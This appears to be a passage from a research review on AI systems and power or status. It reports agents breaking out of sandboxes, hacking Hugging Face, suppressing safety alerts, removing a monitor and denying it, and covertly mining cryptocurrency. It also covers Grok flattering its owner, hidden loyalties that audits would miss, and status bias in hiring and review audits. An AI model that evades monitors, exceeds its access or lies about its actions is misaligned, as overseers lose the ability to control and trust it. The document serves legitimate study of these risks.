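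This produced 3,307 different labels, which a clustering program and some manual editing sorted into five broad categories. Practical values made up 31.4% of all values expressed, and values about knowledge and reasoning 22.2%. The most common labels were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%.

A few rare labels looked more worrying, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each appeared in less than 0.16% of conversations, and most in about 0.01%, or roughly 30 conversations. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, says the most likely explanation is jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get around a model's guardrails. Huang and colleagues found that the rare labels were associated with particular tasks, and they reported possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams.

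Jailbreaks are a plausible explanation, but fiction could produce the same labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cleanly separate Claude's own values from content it writes on request. A prayer written for a user, for example, may get the label "religious devotion", and a villain's speech could get the label "dominance". To protect privacy, nobody at Anthropic read the conversations in the sample, so Huang and colleagues cannot report how many of the 30 or so were jailbreaks, how many were stories and how many were ordinary requests for advice.

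### The developer as examiner

Only Anthropic could have done this study, because only Anthropic has the conversations. It published its prompts and the frequency of every label, including the unflattering ones. But it is hard to judge how far to trust the company here, because it was studying its own product and used that product to do the analysis.

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and judged them accurate in 98.8% of cases. However, the reviewers could already see the labels they were judging, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. A label that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would also hardly ever appear among 80. If Claude wrongly wrote "dominance" once in every 10,000 conversations, this would produce about 31 cases. The check is therefore good evidence that common labels are accurate, but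 it provides almost no evidence about the rare labels that matter most here.

The study could just as easily undercount values of power and public image. Huang and colleagues concede that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it. Claude might apply the label "professionalism" to an email that gives an ambitious manager credit for a colleague's work. The privacy filter also removes any value that appears in only one or a few conversations.

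"Dominance" is also only part of what psychologists mean by power. Anthropic's summary mentions a user who wants help apologizing for a mistake. The answer could stress either accountability or reputation management, and stressing reputation management would be a clear case of face. Outside researchers could search the published list for labels about reputation, prestige, wealth and authority, and add up their frequencies. This would take little work and give a rough but useful first estimate of how often Claude expresses power values.

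A chatbot that talks about status may be mirroring a user who brought it up. When users expressed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude expressed the same value about 20% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether such mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

### The 2026 successor

In July 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and among 20 languages. The researchers merged the earlier labels into 339 values, had Claude mark which ones appeared in each conversation, and looked for values that tend to occur together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

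This gave four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. None of them is about power, but this is only mildly reassuring because the method was very unlikely to find such an axis. The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations, and a value that appears once in 10,000 conversations contributes almost nothing to them, however dangerous it is.

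The axis between candor and execution comes closest to public image. At the candor end, Claude admits uncertainty, and at the execution end it gives a more polished and confident answer. Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution. However, Opus 4.6 was also more likely to stay within the scope of the request, so its lean towards execution may reflect efficiency rather than a concern for looking competent.

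Anthropic seems to be the only large developer to have published studies like these. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its employees' coding agents, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, but that system looks for emerging risks and does not catalogue values. Outsiders could learn more from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Huang and colleagues ran their prompts on a few of these conversations to illustrate their method, and anyone could run the prompts on the rest.

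### Grok and its owner's image

The best-known case involving public image concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The image in question was Musk's, not the chatbot's.

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), an independent researcher, watched it search X for Musk's posts. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" from the model's visible reasoning.

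xAI's explanation was that Grok, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should align with xAI or Musk. The company then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

Four months later, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that Grok called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model.

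That may explain some of the posts, but probably not all of them. The reporter in AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) asked Grok whom it would choose for various jobs. It preferred Musk to Naomi Campbell for a fashion show and to Monet for a painting, though nothing in the questions pushed it towards Musk. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* lists a report that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than its predecessor, but a general habit of flattering users would not explain praise for someone who wasn't in the conversation.

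Behaviour like this could come from an instruction, from search results or from training. Two simple experiments would help to tell them apart.

| Change | Instruction is the cause | Search results are the cause | Training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the system prompt | Praise stops | Praise continues | Praise continues |
| Switch off search | Praise continues | Praise stops | Praise continues |

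If Grok still praised Musk after both changes, a tester could tell it that somebody else owns xAI. If Grok then praised the new owner instead, that would suggest it had learned loyalty to whoever owns it, whereas continued praise for Musk would suggest it had learned admiration for him in particular, perhaps from his fans' posts.

In the July episode, Grok chose to search for Musk's posts before it saw any results, so the results cannot have caused the search. MacRumors also points out that the behaviour went against the system prompt. The behaviour therefore most likely came from a habit, learned in training, of working out what the model's maker would want. A new system prompt can suppress such a habit without removing it. The November praise may have had the same source, but xAI has not published the tests that would show whether it did.

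Even if Grok had learned loyalty to Musk, it would not necessarily value its own status as well as his. The difference may matter little to the public, since a chatbot that makes its owner look good promotes that person's status whatever the cause. These episodes are also weak evidence about current versions of Grok, which are several releases newer.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures concern control more directly. In July, during internal tests of cybersecurity skills, several of its models got past restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

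OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. Researchers told a model to post its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model got around its restrictions and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

More cases followed in the autumn. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, two agents weakened the systems that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). One had been told not to post in Slack while it searched there. It first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts,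 then decided that it did and had them suppressed. The other was copying part of a program and had the monitor removed to match the original, although another agent had told it never to do this. When the user asked, it denied having removed anything.

### Over-persistence or a wish for control

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggests that the October cases could be "benign" over-persistence. On this reading, the agent is trying to finish its task and treats a safeguard as one more obstacle. The company admits it has no satisfying explanation yet.

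Several facts fit this reading. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, quoted by Reece (2026), the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and some took greater risks as they put in more reasoning effort. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce, an outside research group, found agents that began to probe government websites while trying to answer ordinary research questions, but only after conventional methods had failed. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have less reason to wait for an obstacle.

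Some experts, including Alex Stamos and Alan Woodward, argue that the models simply did what people asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes both and disagrees. It cites a Reuters report that one agent left notes on how agents could free themselves from internal constraints, though it is unknown whether this was related to the hack. In Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research points out that agents also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking, which suggests a deeper cause than a task that rewards break-ins.

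OpenAI's reading is hardest to reconcile with evidence from Ajeya Cotra, one of three outsiders who investigated the July incident, because persistence at one task does not explain the behavior she described. In a passage quoted by Fast Company Middle East, she wrote that agents often helped their "peers" or tried to make the "swarm" more capable even when this had no particular benefit for their own task.

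An Astral Codex Ten post, *The Hugging Face Incident*, offers an intermediate explanation. Training may give a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. Cotra's observation fits the last of these. The behavior would be instrumental power-seeking that had become a habit, rather than a drive for rank or for rule over people.

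This seems the best explanation of what OpenAI has made public, but a wish for control remains possible. The company plans three kinds of test, according to Help Net Security. It will build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activations. A paired evaluation could give an agent two nearly identical jobs. In one, a safety monitor is in the way, and in the other, a harmless component is equally in the way:

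gap = rate of removing the monitor − rate of removing the harmless component

If the agent removes the monitor in 12% of runs and the harmless component in 11%, it is careless with obstacles in general, but if it removes the harmless component in only 2%, it is targeting monitors specifically. Rerunning the October cases from the moment of decision would show whether the agents reason their way to the same action nearly every time or only once in a thousand runs.

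Even a large gap would not prove that an agent values control, because an agent that seeks reward also has reason to avoid being caught. OpenAI may already be able to tell from its logs whether its agents seek or keep access that their tasks don't require. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* reports that an agent called ROME secretly diverted computing capacity during its training to mine cryptocurrency. Logs would help to explain this too, but one would also need to know ROME's rewards and instructions to tell whether it desired wealth, as its behavior suggests.

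### Frequencies, logs and effects on users

Nobody outside the companies knows how common such behaviour is. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* also cites a study, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, in which reports of AI systems misleading users or getting around safeguards rose fivefold from late 2025 to early 2026. If use of agents also rose fivefold over that period, the number of reports relative to use did not change. Companies also miss cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover two incidents that it rated as critical.

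Anthropic has provided one of the few estimates of how often such incidents occur. It scanned 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, about one in 47,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident. The rate is also hard to interpret because the incidents depended on internet access that the models had by mistake, and the rate among runs with such access could be far higher.

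Outsiders rarely see AI companies' logs. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and the company could redact what they published. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They had more access than outsiders usually get, but their investigation covered only one incident over less than three weeks. Transluce worked from outside the company and could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI. Reporting rules don't make up for this limited access. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents filling a German wiki with their messages fit neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident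 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A random sample of logs, chosen and read by outsiders, would be more informative than any number of incidents that a company selects.

The largest gap in the evidence is how these values affect users. Anthropic acknowledges that it has measured which values Claude expresses but not their effect on the people who talk to it. It suggests asking users about their wellbeing and trust and correlating the answers with the values in their conversations. A correlation could mislead, because people who care about status may both prompt the chatbot to express status-related values and feel differently about it. Randomly assigning users to versions that emphasize status more or less, for several months, would avoid this problem. For Grok, researchers could run a much simpler experiment by showing some people its praise of Musk and others a neutral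 answer, then asking both groups what they think of him.

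## Audits of whether AI decisions favour people who already have status

A system whose output never mentions status can still favour people who have it when it ranks job applicants, reviews papers or recommends a salary. In most recent audits, an applicant's name makes little difference to hiring decisions, while a famous university or journal still brings an advantage, usually a small one. The favouritism appears to be worse in advice about pay.

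### Changing one detail

An auditor writes a case, makes a copy that differs only in a status cue, and gives both versions to the model. The cue may be a university, an employer, a name, a dialect or a sign of wealth. Because everything else is the same, a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the cue.

Economists developed the audit method to study employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American firms and found that those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. An AI model with no memory of earlier conversations can judge the same résumé thousands of times, whereas a human employer would notice if it arrived twice.

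Auditors usually report one of two measures:

gap = share of high-status versions selected − share of low-status versions selected

flip rate = share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions

If a model selects only the high-status version in 35 of 1,000 pairs and only the low-status version in 25, the flip rate is 6%, but the gap in selection rates is one percentage point. A high flip rate may therefore mean only that the model is inconsistent.

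### Names and universities in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real American job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

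Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as the largest racial effect they measured. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which used Indian names, also found no overall difference, but it did find differences for particular combinations of model and job.

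Models might behave well in an audit because they recognise it as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for. In most cases, the models called it a test of fairness or bias. They hardly ever did so when the applications also differed in quality. Tests disguised in this way also found no racial gap in the ranking of job applicants, so recognition of the test is unlikely to explain that result. The disguised tests of lending and triage were less sensitive and could have missed a small gap.

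Names mainly signal race and gender, so audits that vary only the name reveal little about prestige. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four small models score candidates from 0 to 10. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored 0.30 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, while names made no significant difference. To separate prestige from country, the researchers added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige then raised scores by 0.19 points, and being in a rich country raised them by 0.13. The Mexican university did not score significantly higher than the little-known American one, so it is uncertain which factor matters more.

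Publishing in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal, of which Leyva-Vázquez is editor-in-chief, was worth far more, at 1.94 points. *Nature* selects its articles strictly, so publication there is some evidence of quality, and a preference for it is not necessarily a bias.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the effects of prestige and demographic cues on the decisions of 11 models. Changing a source or credential to a less prestigious one flipped 5.8% of decisions, compared with 2.2% for changing names and other demographic details. However, trivial changes to punctuation or wording flipped about 5%, so the average for prestige is barely above noise. The prestige rates for hiring (10.9%) and investment advice (22.6%) are more convincing, although each is based on only about 110 decisions. Some flips may also be reasonable. In one case, the source of a stock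 analysis changed from a top JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog, and a careful investor might well take that into account.

### Scholars and their papers

Academic peer review is a good place to look for prestige effects because the reviewer can judge the whole work. For *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) disguised ten papers from a leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and attributed them to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby. They then had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer, collecting 402,500 responses.

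The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower for quality, and the reviewer scored them about 0.6% lower. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which is only just statistically significant, and the editor's did not change detectably. In the reviewer's rejection rate, women fared 1.6 percentage points worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and prestige could matter more for borderline work.

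Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, included such work. They gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected, and varied the author's university. These are some of the results for the accepted papers:

| Model | Higher rating with highly ranked university | Higher rating with lower-ranked university | Same rating |
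|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Most ratings did not change, but when they did, the highly ranked university usually gained. Having 100 papers at top venues also helped, as did being a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that a model gave it. On this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the other in 27.7%. They interpret this as a bias that training hides. But a difference of 0.01 counts as favouring a university, so the preference may be very small even if it is common.

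Fame has a similar effect in economics. According to *Prestige over merit*, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that models could tell good papers from weak ones, but rated the same papers higher when they carried the names of leading male economists or elite institutions than when they carried no names.

When models recommend reading, they also favour work that is already well known. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models writing reference lists strongly preferred highly cited papers and prestigious venues, while biases of gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than in real citations. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT favoured highly cited, older work from renowned journals. Part of this preference may come from familiarity, since a famous paper appears many times in the training data and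 a model asked for references from memory will recall it more easily, whether or not it favours high-status authors.

Not all models favour people with high status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of the people asking for it. Most of the models chose PhD candidates over tenured professors. The three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured people from poorer countries, while the two small open models favoured people from richer regions. In a pilot, the models approved every request that arrived alone, so these preferences appeared only when the models had to choose between people.

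### Advice about pay

Models can also affect a person's position through the salary advice they give. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) asked four models for salary targets, with 20,000 queries each, and signalled gender only through names. All four recommended higher targets to men, by an average of $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model.

In the hiring audits, by contrast, most newer models favoured women or neither sex. One possible reason for the difference is that a yes-or-no decision hides small differences that show up in a dollar figure. *Can AI Judge You?* found that yes-or-no decisions often failed to reflect even relevant changes in qualifications. A model that passes a hiring audit may therefore still give unfair career advice.

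Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models on pay and pricing questions from Indian technology workers. Their 39,150 prompts varied one stated detail at a time, such as caste, religion, disability or whether the person came from a city or a village. They measured the difference between two answers as a percentage of the average:

gap = |answer A − answer B| / average of A and B × 100

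If a model suggests ₹900,000 to one person and ₹1,100,000 to another, the gap is 20%. The gap averaged 20.2% and ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. For most models, it was largest between urban and rural users.

These gaps do not show that the models consistently favoured high-status groups. The formula doesn't measure which group gets more, so random variation also increases the gap. Nair and colleagues checked whether the same groups came out ahead each time, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). The highest model average was only 0.344, and the models with the largest gaps were among the least consistent. Much of the 20.2% may therefore be instability, which is still bad for users who rely on the models' figures but would not entrench a hierarchy the way a stable preference would.

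### Dialect

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that a model can appear unbiased when a prompt names a group but still show bias when the prompt only hints at it. They gave models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the speaker. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives, even though they described African Americans fairly favourably when the prompt mentioned race. Larger models were no better, and training from human feedback widened the gap between how models responded to explicit mentions of race and how they responded to dialect.

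Training may contribute to bias in AI decisions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training from human feedback, often disfavour text in African American English.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) repeated the test with ten open models and added Nigerian Standard English, the prestigious language of schools and offices, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on. The models judged speakers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. The changes below are approximate and relative to Standard American English.

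| Variety | Probability of negative words | Probability of positive words |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | +17% | −11% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +13% | +7% to +10% |
| Nigerian Standard English | −15% | +5% |

The contrast between the Nigerian varieties suggests that prestige matters separately from nationality. But Pidgin made positive words more likely too, so the net penalty is small. Abdullah and Orji write that the models penalised Nigerian Standard English speakers as neighbours and roommates. This seems mistaken, because their average mixes positive and negative words. As roommates, these speakers received fewer negative words and slightly more positive ones. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and the standard ones may simply have been more polished than the American originals, which came from Twitter.

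The effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial statements, such as liking red or blue. They were also measured in word probabilities rather than decisions about a lease. Hidden dialect bias persists in some newer open models, but its practical importance is unknown. The bias may depend on the format. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found more bias when a model compared two texts directly than when it judged them one at a time. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged texts one at a time, but did so less reliably in direct comparisons.

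### A preference for existing arrangements

Chatbots also tend to favour whatever is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. They asked six chatbots about climate policies with a drawback, such as pausing wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. One version presented the pause as a new proposal, and the other as an existing policy that the user was considering repealing.

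The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each policy as either existing or new, which gave 28,800 responses. The chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The reported odds of support were 7.5 times as high for existing policies. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, so the reported figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the scenarios. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the same bias.

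PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

A preference for the status quo favours existing arrangements regardless of who benefits, so it differs from a preference for high-status people. A chatbot with this bias would defend an existing inheritance tax against rich families who want to abolish it, but it would also defend an old rule that reserves club membership for those families. The bias entrenches a hierarchy only where current arrangements support one. Researchers could separate the two preferences by varying both whether a policy is new and whether it benefits high-status or low-status people.

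### Three explanations for a status advantage

A model may favour a Harvard author because it has learned that Harvard papers tend to be better. It may use the name as a shortcut instead of judging the paper properly. Or it may treat status as good in itself, which would be closest to holding power as a value. The following tests could help tell these explanations apart.

| Test | Learned correlation | Shortcut | Status as good in itself |
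|---|---|---|---|
| Add conclusive evidence of quality | Advantage disappears | Advantage may persist if the model ignores the evidence | Advantage persists |
| Make the model assess each criterion before deciding | Little change | Advantage shrinks | Little change |
| Allocate something unrelated to quality, such as the last seat on a bus | No advantage | Little or no advantage | Advantage persists |

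Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carries no information in their audit because the papers are identical. But the model doesn't know this. It sees one paper at a time and may be unsure of its own judgement. Suppose it combines its impression of a paper with the average for the author's university:

estimate = 0.9 × impression of the paper + 0.1 × university's average

If a paper seems worth 80, the estimate is 80 when its university averages 80 and 79.2 when its university averages 72. This 1% penalty matches the one Howell and colleagues found for the editor, and it could come from ordinary statistical reasoning.

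Such reasoning depends on beliefs that can be wrong. When Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano invent authors' CVs, it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. This evidence is indirect because a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reviews.

The models' written comments also cite affiliation as evidence. In one review that Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote, the model wrote that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon University, "so that's a good sign". This is consistent with a learned correlation or a shortcut. The choice of PhD candidates over professors in *Need or Reputation?* and the large models' preferences for poorer countries are some evidence against the idea that models value status in general for its own sake. But none of these audits ran all three tests, so the cause remains uncertain.

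To tell a sound correlation from an exaggerated one, auditors also need to know how well a model recognises quality. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this without knowing the applicants' true ranking.

### Compared with people

A model's bias should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise decide. On race, the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit compare well with employers. A field experiment at 108 large American firms found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names, while no model in the audit from 2024 or later significantly favoured them. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a larger gap of 3.0 points in the opposite direction, which is also unequal treatment.

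Human reviewers also favour prestigious authors. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, authors from top institutions had lower acceptance rates when reviewers did not know who wrote the paper. But Howell and colleagues did not have people judge the same manuscripts as GPT-4o-mini, so their audit cannot show whether the model favours prestigious authors more or less than human reviewers do.

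*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models with published results on people. In one case, the expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. The choice of university changed people's rating of the likelihood of a death sentence by 1.5 points out of 10, but changed the models' ratings by only 0.1 to 0.6. In another case, prestige was a disadvantage. People made a prestigious company pay three times as much compensation as an ordinary one, and the models made it pay 1.6 to 3.0 times as much. The comparison is rough because each version had only ten runs and the human figures came from different cases.

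### Hiding the cue

The simplest way to keep status from affecting a decision is to remove it from the input. Howell and colleagues point out that this is easier to enforce for a model than for a person, because the model receives only the text it is given. But removing names may not be enough. Before the researchers disguised the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of them. Résumés contain other clues, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering, which *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) uses to test hiring in Singapore.

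Basu and Chakraborty also tried having the model only extract facts from each case, while a fixed set of rules made the decision. In hiring, the flip rate fell to zero. Across all areas, it fell for seven of nine models but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because that model extracted facts inconsistently. Fixed rules can also favour people who already have status. For example, a rule that awards points for a famous university would produce the same unfair result every time.

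### How small advantages could add up

A career involves many selections, so even a modest advantage can grow. The following is arithmetic, not a finding. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of high-status and low-status candidates who are equally good. In each round, 60% of the high-status candidates and 50% of the others get through, which multiplies the odds that a remaining candidate has high status by 1.2. After five rounds:

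odds = 1 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49

share with high status = 2.49 / (1 + 2.49) ≈ 71%

The effect of repeated selection depends heavily on the size of the advantage. At the rejection rates in *Prestige over merit*, the reviewer passes 93.3% of high-status papers and 92.8% of the others, so five rounds would raise the high-status share only from 50% to about 50.7%. Prestige would matter more where few candidates succeed and the model must choose between nearly equal ones.

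A candidate's advantage could grow from one round to the next, since winning a prestigious fellowship strengthens their CV. It could also shrink if a later round has better evidence of ability. Small effects elsewhere, such as agents' deference to job titles or the reach that prestige brings on social media, might add to the advantage, but nobody has measured them together.

None of these audits reports field evidence that AI has made a hierarchy harder to change, because they use invented applicants and simulated decisions and do not follow anyone's career. The use of AI in real decisions is growing. Howell and colleagues cite a trial at a machine learning conference in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after feedback from a language model. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face claims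 of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. These are allegations, and they concern discrimination more than prestige. To test whether AI entrenches status, researchers could introduce a screening model at randomly chosen offices of a large employer, then compare over several years how many people from little-known universities each office hires and promotes.

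## How shared AI systems could concentrate influence

The audits of hiring and peer review examined one decision at a time, but many people now consult the same few AI systems, so whoever shapes one of these systems can influence many decisions at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

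Researchers have described several ways in which this could concentrate influence.

| Mechanism | Who gains influence | What the AI system needs |
|---|---|---|
| An owner builds in loyalty | The owner, or whoever controls the training | Obedience |
| Institutions come to need people less | Owners of AI, and possibly AI systems | Good work at a low price |
| Users and models learn from each other | Developers, and people whose views were common at the start | Users' trust |

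An obedient system that does not seek power can still help a person who does. This is the main reason a low power score is not enough to show that a system is safe.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize control of a country needs help from soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They worry about leaders who replace their staff with openly loyal AI systems, developers who give AI systems hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the strongest systems.

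A plot that needs fewer human accomplices generally gives fewer people the chance to refuse. As a hypothetical example, if a plot needs 50 people and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI systems that would never expose the plot replace 45 of them, that chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real accomplices influence each other, so the true numbers would differ.

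The plotters would want a system that defers to them. Such a system might well score low on power values, since one that wanted power for itself would be a less reliable tool. Power values would still add a danger. If the plotters had replaced all their human accomplices with AI systems, they would have nobody left to keep those systems in check, and a system that valued control could then keep control for itself.

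Secret loyalties are the hardest of these problems to rule out. If a loyalty affects only one in a million prompts, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of triggering it. Users quickly noticed Grok searching for Musk's opinions because the searches were visible, but a competent person who planted a secret loyalty would hide such signs.

All of these are scenarios that depend on armed forces and governments giving AI systems roles in which the systems' obedience would decide whether a coup succeeds, and on one group getting far enough ahead of its rivals. They help to identify what to guard against, but they don't show how likely a coup is.

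### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that past power grabs needed the cooperation of many people. It tries to preserve that check by asking Claude to refuse to help, as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to bodies such as courts and the press, and whether those involved act openly. Anthropic accepts that people seek power and advantage legitimately in ordinary political and business life, but it absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

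OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the late-2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow uses of its models that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It also forbids the models to help manipulate the political views of specific people or groups, or to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials.

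The ban on independent goals addresses a model that seeks power, but it does little to stop an ambitious owner from using an obedient model to gain power. Anthropic addresses this second risk more directly, but its approach relies on Claude's judgement, and Claude might wrongly refuse to help a lawful government in an emergency or a protest movement with no official standing. Under either approach, the company that wrote the rules can also train a version without them.

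Ordinary safety tests reveal little about compliance here, because most of their harmful requests come from users. A better test would give a model the same improper order, such as adding a hidden loyalty to a new system, from a stranger and apparently from its developer's chief executive:

gap = refusal rate for the stranger − refusal rate for the chief executive

If a model refuses a stranger 98% of the time and a chief executive 60% of the time, the gap in refusal rates is 38 percentage points. A test of this gap would have to look realistic, because Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often recognise fairness audits.

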